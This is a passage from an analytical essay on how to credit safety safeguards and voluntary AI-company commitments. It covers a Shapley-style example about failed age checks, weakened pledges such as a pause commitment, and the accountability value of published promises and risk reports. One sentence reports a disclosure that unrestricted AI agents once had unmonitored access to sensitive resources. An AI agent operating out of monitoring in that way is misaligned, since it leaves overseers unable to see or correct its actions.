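Credit should depend on the months and people that a safeguard actually covered. In the earlier age-check example, a lawsuit brought checks to one company ten months before a statute required them, so its but-for effect was ten company-months. Suppose the company's software failed unnoticed from March to August, until a journalist tested it and the company repaired it on 1 September. The lawsuit's effect then falls to the four company-months of early checks that worked. If the failure would otherwise have lasted until the statute took effect in January, the journalist was also necessary for those four months, and a Shapley calculation gives the lawsuit and the journalist two company-months each.

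This may seem harsh on the plaintiffs, who did not write the software. They keep the credit for winning the settlement, just as a legislator keeps the credit for passing a law that a regulator neglects, but they cannot claim to have protected users during the months when the checks were not working. The company should also take some blame, particularly if it was advertising the checks at the time.

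Weakened pledges need slightly different treatment, because a company may have kept a promise for as long as it was in force. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted in some form from 2023 to 2026 and may have influenced other companies' policies and the state laws. Dropping the commitment does not undo any such influence, but nobody should cite it as a current protection. If the company never reached the conditions for a pause, it is also hard to tell whether the promise changed its behavior. Where a commitment has moved to another document, as Anthropic's on security audits did, the investigator should check that document before recording the commitment as lost.

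### The value of a published promise

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that a promise has value before anyone has confirmed that the company is keeping it, because publishing it lets others hold the company to it. There is good evidence for this. Zhu could measure weakened commitments only because companies had published the earlier versions. Calvin could criticise Anthropic for abandoning its pledge because the pledge was public. Under SB 53, a covered company that publishes a framework and then ignores it risks a penalty.

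Risk reports can also reveal things outsiders would not have thought to ask about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several uncomfortable disclosures in the August document, including that unrestricted agents once had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. The contractor gap became public in the same way. A company that only wanted to look safe would have had reason to leave these out.

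Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that a well-written policy can also persuade outsiders that they need not check whether the company follows it. The value of a promise therefore depends on whether anybody checks it and how easily the company can rewrite it unnoticed. If a journalist or an evaluator catches a lapse and the company fixes it, the promise and the check both contributed and should share the credit.

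Relying on published evidence also penalises developers that disclose more, and investigators should correct for this. Anthropic's lapses take up much of this evidence partly because Anthropic disclosed them and let METR examine its claims. A developer that publishes nothing has no documented gaps or weakened commitments, so an investigator who only subtracts credit for known lapses will favour it. Its safeguards should instead count as unconfirmed.
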